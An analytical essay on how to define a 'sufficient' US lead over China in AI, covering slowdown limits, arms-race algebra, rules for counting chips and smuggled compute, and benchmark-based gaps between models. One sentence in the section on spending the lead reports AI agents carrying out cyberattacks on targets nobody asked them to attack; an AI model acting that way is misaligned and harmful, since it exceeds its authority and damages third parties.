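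Neither argument shows why the lead should be 12 or 24 months in particular. Anthropic offers the range as what better policy might achieve, not as what defenders need. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued earlier in Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* that every month of lead matters for safety. If each month matters as much as the one before, no lead is ever sufficient. The drafter has to find the point where an extra month adds little, as McNamara's analysts did with megatons. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the question because it competes with the Chinese developers it wants to hold back. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares the company's certainty on the subject to religious dogma.

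### Spending the lead

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed using the lead to gain time for safety. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should slow the improvement of their models. His first reason is that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI had made progress much faster since about the summer. His second is that, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a group of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei thinks even one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used them to make AI systems do what people intend.

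He also sets a limit on how far democracies can slow down by themselves. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, quotes the key words: any slowdown is "limited by the lead" over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party. If American companies slow by more than that, Amodei warns, projects associated with the party will pull ahead. His limit amounts to a simple inequality:

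months of slowdown ≤ present lead − lead the country must keep

If the present lead is six months and the country can accept ending up level, its companies can fall six months behind their original schedule. If the country must keep the 12-month lead that Anthropic called for in May, it has no room to slow down and must gain six months to reach even that minimum. To spend a year on safety and still keep a 12-month lead, it would need to start with a lead of 24 months, the top of Anthropic's range. Months used for the chief executive's proposal therefore cannot also count toward the company's target.

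Two of Amodei's proposals could ease this. He would withhold chips and chipmaking equipment from China, which could lengthen the lead, and he wants governments to seek an agreement with China, which could allow both sides to slow down together. Companies also don't have to stop completely. If they work at half speed while the rival works at full speed, a six-month lead lasts a year.

The lead might last longer, because the rival's speed may depend on that of American companies. The essay *America First* suggests that slowing American laboratories would probably also slow developers elsewhere who build on their work. If half of the rival's progress came from copying, halving American companies' speed would reduce the rival's to three-quarters. The American companies would then lose three months of their lead in a year instead of six. The essay acknowledges that this is speculation, and a drafter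 would need to know how much of the rival's progress comes from copying.

Shultz objects to a different assumption, that Chinese developers would carry on regardless. He says Amodei implies, without evidence, that people in China don't care about losing control of AI. If Chinese developers slowed down for reasons of their own, the inequality would allow American companies more room to slow down too.

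Amodei seems to have changed his view of how much room the United States has to slow down. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he said it was "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, still insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first, but proposes legal speed limits on AI that improves itself. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads Amodei as now believing that America's lead is big enough to allow reasonable precautions, and he agrees. Both are treating the lead as sufficient, and an official would want to know how many months of lead that assumes.

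The meaning of a lead measured in months also changes with the pace of AI progress. If AI starts to improve twice as fast, a six-month lead covers twice as large a difference in ability, but a hospital still needs just as long to install a software update. The same lead can therefore become more valuable for attack without becoming more useful for defence.

### What one side can do to the other

In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI and education, responds to Amodei's September essay by asking what the lead is supposed to be in. He agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, and that democracies need enough capability to deter attack and defend themselves. But he argues that a lead matters only when it is a real difference in "what one side can do to the other".

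In his example, China can launch cyberattacks against American weapons and infrastructure, and American systems can't detect, counter or recover from the attacks. That would be a serious danger regardless of which country scored higher on a general test of AI. He would ask whether any supposed advantage works outside a benchmark, can defeat the other side's countermeasures, and will outlast the next model release.

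The resulting functional criterion might read: "An attacker using any AI model more than six months old shall be unable to cut off water to more than 1 per cent of the population for longer than 48 hours." The drafter needs to know how waterworks fail, what current models add to an attacker's skill and how fast engineers can restore the supply. The size of China's data centres matters only where it helps to predict the attack. A water company can comply partly without AI, for instance by keeping valves that staff can turn by hand.

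Officials can also test part of the standard. If testers mount 300 mock attacks on randomly chosen waterworks and none succeeds, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one such attack in a hundred would succeed. But the result covers only the kinds of attack the testers tried, and a cleverer attacker may think of others.

The main weakness of a functional criterion is that it covers only the harms its drafters anticipated. Anthropic's case for a general lead is strongest on this point. Anthropic expects frontier AI to speed up research in chips, biotechnology and materials, so a country that is ahead in AI could gain an advantage that no drafter foresaw. It also says that a government could field a new military capability "in weeks, not years". Bauschard replies that a model's good test results don't produce drones, because somebody still has to find the minerals, build the factories,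 train the engineers and move the equipment to where the fighting is.

Each of them seems right about a different kind of weapon. A model that finds software flaws can be used as soon as its owner has the chips to run it, so the defender may have little warning. An army of drones needs factories, which take time to build and are visible to satellites. A drafter could therefore rely on narrow criteria for threats that need heavy industry, and add some margin for the unforeseen when threats consist only of software.

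A functional criterion also sets the required result but leaves the cost open. If attackers improve every few months, the water companies may have to spend more each year to meet the same criterion. Wohlstetter's point about the cost of a little more safety applies here too, and the 1 per cent in the clause should reflect what the public is willing to pay.

### Can both rivals have enough?

If only one side can reach a standard, the other will keep building. The clauses of two standards are enough to determine whether they are compatible, without intelligence about either country. The derivation starts with ratios.

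Let A and B stand for the two countries' holdings on the same measure. Country A wants A/B to be at least r, and Country B wants B/A to be at least s. The second demand is the same as saying that A/B may be at most 1/s. Some value of A/B satisfies both countries only if r is no greater than 1/s, which gives the condition:

r × s ≤ 1

Suppose A wants a margin of 20 per cent (r = 1.2) and B wants parity (s = 1). Both requirements are modest, but their product is 1.2, so no pair of holdings will satisfy both countries. If both start with 100 units, A builds up to 120, B matches it, A goes to 144 and B matches that. After ten rounds each has about 619 units and A is still dissatisfied.

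If B would accept 80 per cent of A's holdings, the product r × s is 0.96 and both can be satisfied, but only while A has between 1.2 and 1.25 times as much as B. This range is narrower than the error in most intelligence estimates. If each side may overestimate the other by a fraction e, the condition tightens to r × s ≤ 1/(1 + e)². With errors of up to 20 per cent, the limit is about 0.69. If A still requires 1.2 times B's holdings, B has to accept about 58 per cent of A's.

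Lead times work the same way, with addition in place of multiplication. Let L be A's lead over B in months, which is negative if B is ahead. A wants L to be at least a. B wants its own lead, which is −L, to be at least b. Both can be satisfied only if:

a + b ≤ 0

If A wants to be at least 12 months ahead and B wants to be level, the sum is 12 and the demands conflict. If B can accept being up to 18 months behind, then b is −18, the sum is −6, and any lead for A between 12 and 18 months satisfies both. Anthropic's target is compatible with a Chinese standard only if China is willing to remain at least a year behind. A target of "as large of a lead as possible" conflicts with any limit B sets on how far behind it will fall, unless A is unable to exceed that limit.

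The conflict disappears if the countries care about different measures. Country A could insist on having the best model and Country B on having the most factory robots. But each would have to believe that the other's lead posed no danger to it.

Floors look safer at first. A can have its 50,000 chips and B its 80,000, and no algebra stands in the way. The trouble comes from how the drafters arrived at those numbers. If A's chips help it to attack B, B's planners will raise their floor, and A's may then raise theirs. Let each country need 100 units against all other dangers. Let p be the extra units A needs for every unit that B holds, and q the extra units B needs for every unit that A holds:

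A = 100 + p × B

B = 100 + q × A

The equations resemble those Lewis Fry Richardson used in the 1930s to describe arms races. They have a finite, positive solution only if p × q is less than 1.

| p | q | A needs | B needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 150 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1 | no finite level | no finite level |

In the second row, B's holdings threaten A but A's don't threaten B, so when A buys 50 more units, B has no reason to respond. Floors fully avoid the spiral only in cases like this, where at least one side's means of defence don't raise the threat to the other. When each side's holdings threaten the other a little, both still reach a level where they can stop buying, but they need more units for the same safety. When each unit one side adds requires the other to add a whole unit, neither side can reach a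 sufficient level.

The same condition applies to functional criteria. "B cannot black out our cities" and "A cannot black out our cities" are compatible, and both countries can meet them with backup generators and repaired software. But if A also wants to be able to black out B's cities in retaliation, its criterion contradicts B's, and neither country can concede without failing its own standard. Nuclear planners had the same difficulty when one side's missile defences threatened the other's second-strike capability.

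Defensive and offensive uses of AI are hard to separate. When Firefox's developers repair a flaw that an AI model found, they protect users in China as well as the United States, but the same model could have helped someone exploit the flaw. A rival sees only that the model exists, and may assume it is meant for attack. Beijing could see "a closing window" in a lead that Washington regards as a safety margin. Bauschard cites a March 2025 warning by FP Analytics that if China's leaders believed American companies were close to AI of general human ability, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became lasting.

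A drafter can reduce the conflict by writing the functional criterion first and deriving any lead time from it. If waterworks take nine months to install a repair, their engineers need to learn of a flaw nine months before an attacker can use it. A tenth month adds nothing for that purpose, so the required lead is limited. The country doesn't need to own the best model, provided an ally reliably gives it early access. If the attackers are criminals, countries A and B can both have their nine months, since each is measuring its lead over the criminals. If A and B fear each other, each needs to be nine months ahead of the other, which is impossible. Faster repairs would shorten the lead each needs but never to zero, so each would still need some defences that work even when the other is ahead.

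## Counting computing power

Applying a floor of 50,000 chips or a ratio of ten to one requires a way to count computing power. Compute is the part of AI that comes closest to being a countable stock, but the total depends on the counting rule, which specifies what to count, in which unit, and whom to credit with it.

*How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China* (Pilz and Khan, 2026), a December report for the Institute for Progress, projects how many times as much compute the United States will have as China at the end of 2026. The projected ratio depends on the rule. An American standard could require "at least nine times as much AI compute as China".

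| Counting rule | US-China ratio, end of 2026 | "At least nine times" |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the data centres | about 11 | met |
| Home country of the user | 8.1 | broken |
| Top five developers, by processing speed | 10 | met |
| Top five developers, by memory bandwidth | 6.2 | broken |

The United States meets the clause under two of the rules and fails it under the other two, even though the chips and their locations are the same. An official who wanted to report success could truthfully do so by counting by location, and one who wanted a bigger budget could truthfully report a shortfall by counting by memory bandwidth.

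### From sales to installed chips

Few companies publish how many chips they run, so analysts usually start from sales. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimates how many of Nvidia's recent chips were installed worldwide at the end of 2025, covering the Hopper generation (which includes the H100 and H200) and the newer Blackwell generation (which includes the B300). For the H20, a weakened Hopper chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American export limits, the paper divides 2025 sales of $5.25 billion by a price of $11,500 to get about 460,000 chips. If the average price had been 10 per cent lower, the same sales would have meant about 507,000 chips.

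Annual sales are a flow, while a clause about holdings refers to a stock. The Institute for Progress projection that Scott Alexander cited, a 31-fold American advantage, is a ratio of flows. Suppose Country A starts the year with 100 units of computing power and Country B with 10. If A adds 62 units and B adds 2, A has obtained 31 times as much as B, but its holdings have risen only from 10 times B's to 13.5 times.

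The ratio is even larger for production. In testimony in June 2026, David Feith of the Hudson Institute cited estimates that American production for the year would equal 6.89 million B300 chips, against 62,000 to 160,000 from China's Huawei. The American figure is 43 to 111 times Huawei's. China's holdings are much closer to America's because China has also bought, rented and smuggled American chips. A drafter therefore has to specify whether "compute" means the chips a country made, those it obtained this year or those it holds.

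### Converting chips into one unit

Chips differ too much in speed for a simple count. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calculates it by dividing a chip's top speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. The number of bits is how much memory the chip uses to store each number. With fewer bits it calculates faster but less exactly. The Institute for Progress' estimates convert like this:

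| Nvidia chips installed by end of 2025 | Chips (millions) | 8-bit speed of each (trillion operations a second) | H100-equivalents (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, H200 and H800 | 3.56 | 1,979 | 3.56 |
| H20 | 1.46 | 296 | 0.22 |
| Blackwell chips | 3.10 | 4,500 | 7.05 |
| Total | 8.12 | | 10.83 |

The H20 accounts for 18 per cent of the chips but 2 per cent of the compute. A treaty that counted chips one by one, as New START counted re-entry vehicles, would greatly overstate the computing power of a country that had mostly H20s.

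The conversion is open to dispute because a chip has more than one speed. The institute's specifications for two Nvidia servers with eight chips each are below. Total processing performance, the measure the US government uses in its export rules, is the number of bits multiplied by the speed in trillions of operations a second.

| Measure | B300 server | H200 server | H200s that one B300 is worth |
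|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 64 | 38.4 | 1.7 |
| Median rental price | $41.24 | $22.58 | 1.8 |
| 8-bit speed (quadrillion operations a second) | 36 | 16 | 2.3 |
| Total processing performance | 432,000 | 128,000 | 3.4 |
| Speed in the lowest format each supports | 108 (4-bit) | 16 (8-bit) | 6.8 |

If Country A has 1,000 B300s and Country B has 3,000 H200s, A is ahead on the last two rows and B on the first three.

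The right row depends on the work. Training is mostly limited by how fast the chips calculate. Running a finished model, called inference, is usually limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor, because the chips spend much of their time fetching the model's weights from memory. An official who fears that a rival will train a better model should therefore compare processing speed, and one who fears that a rival will run many hacking programs at once should compare memory bandwidth. In Pilz and Khan's figures for the top developers, the American lead is 10 by processing speed and 6.2 by memory bandwidth. The second figure is probably lower partly because American export limits were set mainly in terms of processing speed. Nvidia cut much of the H20's processing speed to comply, yet the Institute for Progress describes the chip as highly competitive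 on price for some inference.

The choice between 4-bit and 8-bit arithmetic matters even more. Assuming no exports or smuggling, the institute puts the American advantage in compute made in 2026 at 21 times if everyone calculates in 8 bits, and 49 times if American companies make full use of the 4-bit speed of their Blackwell chips. Its figure of 31 comes from total processing performance, a measure in which the formats are interchangeable. At the end of 2025 the institute knew of no leading developer that had trained a large model using the 4-bit speed. If American developers learn to do so, their measured lead could more than double with the same chips.

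Manufacturers' own comparisons are no better a basis for a standard. Nvidia advertises its GB200, a Blackwell product, as 30 times as fast as the H200 at inference. The institute divides that by 2, because Nvidia ran the newer chip in 4 bits and the older one in 8, and by 3.5, because Nvidia assumed the H200s were poorly connected. It then divides by 2.5 because the H200 is cheaper for its performance, which leaves an advantage of 1.7 times. Price is irrelevant when counting how much computing power a country holds, so for that purpose the advantage is about 4.3 times. Experts told the institute that running large models that have to respond quickly would still cost 2.5 to 5 times as much on H200s.

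Rated speed also overstates the performance of chips with bad software. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources going into AI, reports in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of compute on rated speed, but warns that this may not reflect real performance. According to the Institute for Progress, Huawei's chips run on software that often malfunctions and is hard to fix, especially in large clusters. A drafter could correct for this by timing the same set of tasks on each type of chip and using the measured speed. This is feasible for chips on open sale but would be harder for chips that a rival reserves for its own armed forces.

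Standards also need to name the reference chip. Pilz and Khan count in B300-equivalents, while most smuggling estimates use the H100. At 8-bit speed, one B300 equals about 2.3 H100s. Confusing the two units therefore causes an error of more than a factor of two, enough to change whether a country meets the nine-times clause.

### Location, owner and user

Once chips are counted in a common unit, they have to be assigned to countries. The simplest rule credits each chip to the country where it is located. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes an estimate, based on customs records, that uses this rule. It finds that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. That ratio of about seven is well below Pilz and Khan's 11, but it covers several years of accumulation, while theirs is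 a projection for the end of 2026. In autumn 2026, Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution gave a ratio of roughly seven in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, and Parrack (2026) gave nine in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*.

Location is fairly easy to check, because large data centres are hard to hide, but it is a poor guide to who controls the chips. Haslam (2026), in *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned*, reports that one of the two companies is among Nvidia's "preferred partners" and that the other changed its name after the US government blacklisted its Chinese parent. A count by location would treat their chips in California as American, despite the Chinese ownership. American export law also goes by location here, so a sale to a company operating in the United States is not an export, even when the company is a subsidiary of a foreign parent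 (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

The user of the chips may be from a different country than either their owner or the data centre that houses them. For example, a Chinese developer can rent chips over the internet from a Singaporean company whose data centre is in Malaysia. A hypothetical inventory shows that even a small amount of this cross-border use can change the result.

| Units of compute | Located in | Owned by firms from | Used by firms from |
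|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | A | A | A |
| 1 | A | B | B |
| 1 | A | A | B |
| 1 | a third country | the third country | B |
| 9 | B | B | B |

By location, A has 100 units to B's 9, a ratio of 11.1. By ownership, it has 99 to 10, or 9.9. By use, it has 98 to 12, or 8.2. A difference of three units out of 110 turns a comfortable pass into a failure, and the gap between 11.1 and 8.2 is almost the same as the gap between Pilz and Khan's figures for location and user. The ratio is this sensitive because the smaller country's total is the divisor, and one unit is about a tenth of B's holdings but only about 1% of A's.

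Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much compute Chinese firms rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, an analysis from May 2026, starts from the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that American companies sold from 2022 to the end of 2025. Excluding sales to China and to buyers that offer no cloud services leaves about 16 million, and excluding chips reserved by the leading American developers leaves about 9 million that anyone might rent. This is an unrealistic upper bound for Chinese use, since other customers rent chips too. The analysis gives 670,000 as a more likely figure, and ChinaTalk estimates about 1 million. Either amount would be a large share of all the compute Chinese developers have.

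Until November 2026, American rules did little to restrict Chinese developers from renting American compute in data centres abroad. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that the omission may have been deliberate, because renting out chips earns money for American firms, lets Washington see some of what Chinese companies are doing, and gives it something to take away later. Downing (2026) reports in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Nvidia imposed a 51 per cent non-Chinese quota on its overseas cloud partners early that month. The Commerce Department then issued a rule to stop such rentals, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December.

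Whether rented chips should count depends on the kind of attack the standard is meant to prevent. The owner can cut off access, so rented chips would be of little use to China in a war that lasted months. But they would be fully available on the first day of a surprise attack, or for training a model before one. Similarly, if a country's own hospitals and power companies depend on chips in a foreign data centre, it should count those chips towards its capacity only for emergencies in which the owner would keep the service running.

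### Smuggled chips

Smuggled chips do not appear in the customs records of their destination, so they are missing from China's total and may inflate another country's. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be roughly a third of all the compute in China. The estimate covers only chips that physically entered the country, not rented ones.

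Epoch AI estimated the figure in two ways. The first starts with court cases and press investigations into chips that left the legal supply chain in 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Analysts lowered this total for allegations that might be false or exaggerated and raised it for undetected smuggling. They assumed that investigators find about 25 per cent of smuggling, though perhaps as little as 10 or as much as 80 per cent. This gave a median of about 530,000. The second method uses the number of dealers in China and how much each sells. For 2024, the analysts assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. They added chips that bypass the dealers and arrived at about 700,000.

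The similarity between the two methods' answers is only partly reassuring, because some press reports feed into both and the same chips probably appear in both sets of evidence. The detection rate comes partly from studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, since nobody has measured it for chips. Two cases also make up nearly 90 per cent of the alleged total. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI allows that none of the missing 50,000 may have gone to China. In late November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its list of restricted companies.

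The uncertainty about smuggling is large enough to determine alone whether the clause is met. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories. They also imply a world total of about 22 million, and the United States' 72 per cent share of that is roughly 16 million.

| Smuggled into China by end of 2025 | China's total | US-China ratio |
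|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 1.5 million | 10.7 |
| 660,000 | 1.9 million | 8.6 |
| 1.6 million | 2.8 million | 5.7 |

Only the low estimate satisfies "at least nine times". These ratios are rough because they combine figures from different dates, but the spread between them is real.

A newer estimate points towards the upper half of the range. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, say that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. To compare this with the other estimates, an official has to convert this power into a number of chips. An eight-chip H200 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.2 million H200s, each equal to one H100 in 8-bit speed. A B300 server draws 15.1 kilowatts, so the same power would run about 800,000 B300s, equivalent to 1.8 million H100s. The real number is lower if the 1.5 gigawatts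 include cooling. The estimate also covers most of 2026, when more chips could have arrived, so it doesn't contradict Epoch AI's median for the end of 2025.

### How sure an official can be

Errors from prices, conversion, rental and smuggling all affect the final ratio. Pilz and Khan estimate a ratio of 10 for the compute of the top five developers, with an 80 per cent interval from 6 to 18. If their uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which fits those three numbers reasonably well, there is about a 60 per cent chance that the true ratio is at least nine, and so about a 40 per cent chance that an official who reported that the United States met the clause would be wrong.

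The drafter can deal with this by stating the required confidence in the clause. An 80 per cent interval leaves about a 10 per cent chance that the true value is below its lower end, so Pilz and Khan's estimate supports "at least six times" with about 90 per cent confidence. To show "at least nine times" with the same confidence and relative error, the United States would need a central estimate of about 15. It would need half as much compute again because its information about a rival's chips is poor. Better intelligence might cost much less than the additional chips.

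### The ratio to 2030

A standard also has to work in later years, so American policy and Chinese industry both matter. Rhodium Group models two possible American policies. In the transactional scenario, the government lets Chinese companies rent American compute through the big American cloud providers. In the strict scenario, it stops unregulated rental and smuggling and withdraws the licences under which China may buy the H200. The American lead peaks at 7 times in 2027 in the transactional scenario and reaches 12 times in the same year under strict enforcement. By 2030 the outcome depends on how quickly China can expand its own chip production.

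| US-China ratio in 2030 | Chinese production grows slowly | Chinese production grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional policy | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 17 | 5 |

A clause requiring a nine-to-one ratio fails in three of the four cases. Lax American policy combined with slow Chinese growth produces the same ratio as strict policy combined with fast growth, so an official in 2030 couldn't tell from the ratio whether the export controls had worked. Rhodium Group expects American policy to fall between lax and strict.

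There are reasons to doubt the fast-growth cases. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* points to export controls on chipmaking equipment, which make large-scale production more expensive for China. Huawei hopes to catch up partly by stacking layers of circuits, but a separate Epoch AI report notes that Huawei's first such chip will arrive in 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to ship one. The report concludes that China won't close the gap this decade. That conclusion is consistent with a ratio of three or five, since either would be a substantial American lead, but a clause requiring nine needs a much stronger forecast.

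Rhodium Group also mixes two counting rules by comparing compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. In the hypothetical inventory above, that would compare 100 units with 12, and the two units that B's firms use inside A would count for both sides. This is a defensible way to estimate how much China can do, but the results can't be compared directly with a ratio by location or by user.

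### A national cap in chips

The US government has tried once to set levels of computing power for other countries, by limiting their chip imports. The AI Diffusion Rule, a short-lived export framework that the Biden administration issued in January 2025, let 18 close allies and partners buy chips freely, continued to bar China and other embargoed states, and capped imports for most other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, set the caps in total processing performance. Each capped country could import 790 million units from 2025 through 2027. An H100 counts as 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800 units, so the cap was roughly 50,000 H100s.

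The choice of unit put countries that bought the newest chips at a disadvantage in 8-bit work. By the Institute for Progress' specifications, a B300 counts as about 54,000 units because the formula uses its fast 4-bit arithmetic. A country that used its whole allowance on B300s could buy about 14,600 of them. In 8-bit work, these would do as much as 33,000 H100s, a third less than if the country had used its allowance on H100s.

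The 50,000-chip cap was not a firm limit either. A government that agreed with Washington on export controls and security could have its cap doubled to 100,000. A company that passed American security checks could apply for its own allowance of up to 320,000 chips over two years. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count against the cap, so thirty buyers placing one such order each could have brought in as many chips as the cap allowed. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes the rule's further conditions on where and how companies could use the chips. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) explains that the largest American cloud companies had to keep at least half of their installed compute in the United States.

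A supplier chose these levels for its customers, and did not base them on what any country needed to protect its people. A country of 5 million received the same basic cap as one of 200 million. The doubling was a reward for cooperating with Washington, not a response to greater danger. The rule was meant partly to protect security by keeping chips from reaching China through other countries, but the White House also sought influence. It wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails" (*Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

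The caps were never tested in practice because they were withdrawn on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, according to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*. Smuggling estimates suggest how difficult enforcement would have been. Epoch AI's median estimate of chips smuggled into China equals about thirteen national caps, and its 90 per cent interval is twenty-six caps wide.

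### What a stock leaves out

Even a perfect inventory would not show how the chips are used. Some might be idle or not yet connected to power. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) describes how the infrastructure that gives the United States its lead in chips and cloud services also helps Chinese models to spread. A count by location or ownership would credit such a data centre to the United States or its allies, although its customers may depend on a Chinese developer for their AI.

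How a country divides its chips matters as much as the total. Parrack argues that the American lead in compute will become more valuable as AI improves, because more chips can run more AI researchers and, if necessary, more AI workers for the armed forces. Parrack also considers the objection that China might pool its compute while American companies keep theirs separate. If the United States has nine units split evenly among five companies and China puts its one unit into a single project, the largest American project has only 1.8 times as much compute as the Chinese one. A drafter worried about who will build the next frontier model first should count the largest project on each side as well as the national totals.

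The size of the stock also doesn't show how efficiently developers use it, which varies between them and improves each year, or whether the chips are doing civilian or military work, since the same chips can do either. A ratio doesn't show whether the smaller stock is already enough for an attack. The earlier example of a floor assumed that one copy of a capable model needs 30 chips. At that rate, even the lowest estimate in the smuggling table, 1.5 million H100-equivalents, would let China run about 50,000 copies at once. If 10,000 copies were enough to overwhelm another country's defenders, China would already have at least five times as many chips as it needed, whether the American lead was sixfold or elevenfold.

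## Measuring how good the best models are

A country that can run 50,000 copies of a model is dangerous only if the model is good at something harmful. Evaluators measure this by giving models tasks. In 2026, different evaluations put the American lead over China at 3 per cent, three months, eight months and 44 points. All four figures may be right, since they come from different tests, dates and pairs of models. An official reporting whether the country is far enough ahead still has to choose one.

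### Four ways to compare models

The simplest way to compare models is with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which a model's score is the share it solves. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI for the US Commerce Department, built one from 285 difficult hacking exercises. In CAISI's *Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71 per cent of them. DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the best Chinese model CAISI had tested, solved an estimated 32 per cent. With 285 exercises, chance alone can move a score about 5 points either way, which could explain a 3-point gap but not this 39-point one. Scores also depend on the tools and amount of computing that testers allow, which is probably why CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing software, tend to be lower than other testers'.

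Most published rankings combine several benchmarks, and the result depends on how they are weighted. Across CAISI's nine benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by an average of 14 points. Three of the nine are maths contests, where the two models were almost level. If the five subjects are weighted equally, rather than the nine benchmarks, the average gap is 20 points.

CAISI itself doesn't average percentages. It borrows a method from school testing, item response theory, which estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together:

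chance of solving a task = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI scales ability so that an extra 200 points triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, a difference of 460 points, so GPT-5.5's odds of success are about 12.5 times DeepSeek's. GPT-5.5 should succeed 93 per cent of the time on a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, and almost never fail on one that DeepSeek solves 97 per cent of the time. The same difference in ability therefore raises the success rate by 43 percentage points on the harder task and by less than 3 on the easier one.

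A third method is head-to-head voting. Users read two anonymous answers to their question and pick the better one, and each model gets a rating based on its wins, as in chess. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index compares the two countries in this way and gives a gap of 2.7 per cent. On ratings of around 1,500, that is about 40 points, which means voters would prefer the American model's answer about 56 times in 100. The percentage is arbitrary, because adding 1,000 points to every rating would reduce it to 1.6 per cent without changing any votes. Votes also measure what people like, and few voters could judge whether a piece of attack code works.

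The fourth method measures how long a task a model can complete. METR, the non-profit evaluator, records how long tasks take skilled people and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data to compare open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed ones, which people can use only through the developer. The closed leader could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open model could, and the length that closed models could handle was doubling every 5.5 months. That gives a lag in months:

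lag = doubling time × log₂(ratio of task lengths) = 5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months

If the leading closed model can complete a 12-hour task, the open model can complete one of about 7 hours. Task length is easier to picture than an index point, and its scale is not capped at 100 per cent.

### The estimates for 2026

Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm, states the gap between US and Chinese AI as a percentage, and its analysts refer to LiveBench, a public ranking of models. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that the firm put the gap at 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June, after an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (Cheng, China Daily, 2026) puts the gap at about 3 per cent by October, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September.

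Most other evaluators measure the gap in months, from when an American or closed model first reached a score to when a Chinese or open-weight model matched it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368, but an earlier Claude model had reached 337 about 93 days before.

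Epoch AI makes a similar comparison with its own general index, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also from Epoch AI, covers cybersecurity alone. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compares hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives separate matches for overall and cyber ability.

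| Source | Date (2026) | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Spring | Best model from each country, by votes | 2.7 points |
| CAISI | May | DeepSeek V4 Pro with US models, five subjects | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May | Open with closed models, general index | 4 months, or 8 points |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June | Best models from each country | 6% |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2 with US models | 6 months overall, 4 in cyber |
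| AISI | July | Two Chinese open models with closed ones, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | October | Best models from each country | 3% |
| Barry | October | GLM-5.3 with closed models, cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December | Kimi K3.1 Pro with closed models, general index | 3 months |

Several rows compare open models with closed ones, which isn't quite the same as comparing China with the United States. In Raschka's comparison, Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the closed leader. China therefore leads by about three months among models that anyone can download.

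None of the estimates given in months would meet a requirement for the 12-month lead that Anthropic wants. CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 and Barry's for cybersecurity would meet a six-month requirement, but Raschka's would not.

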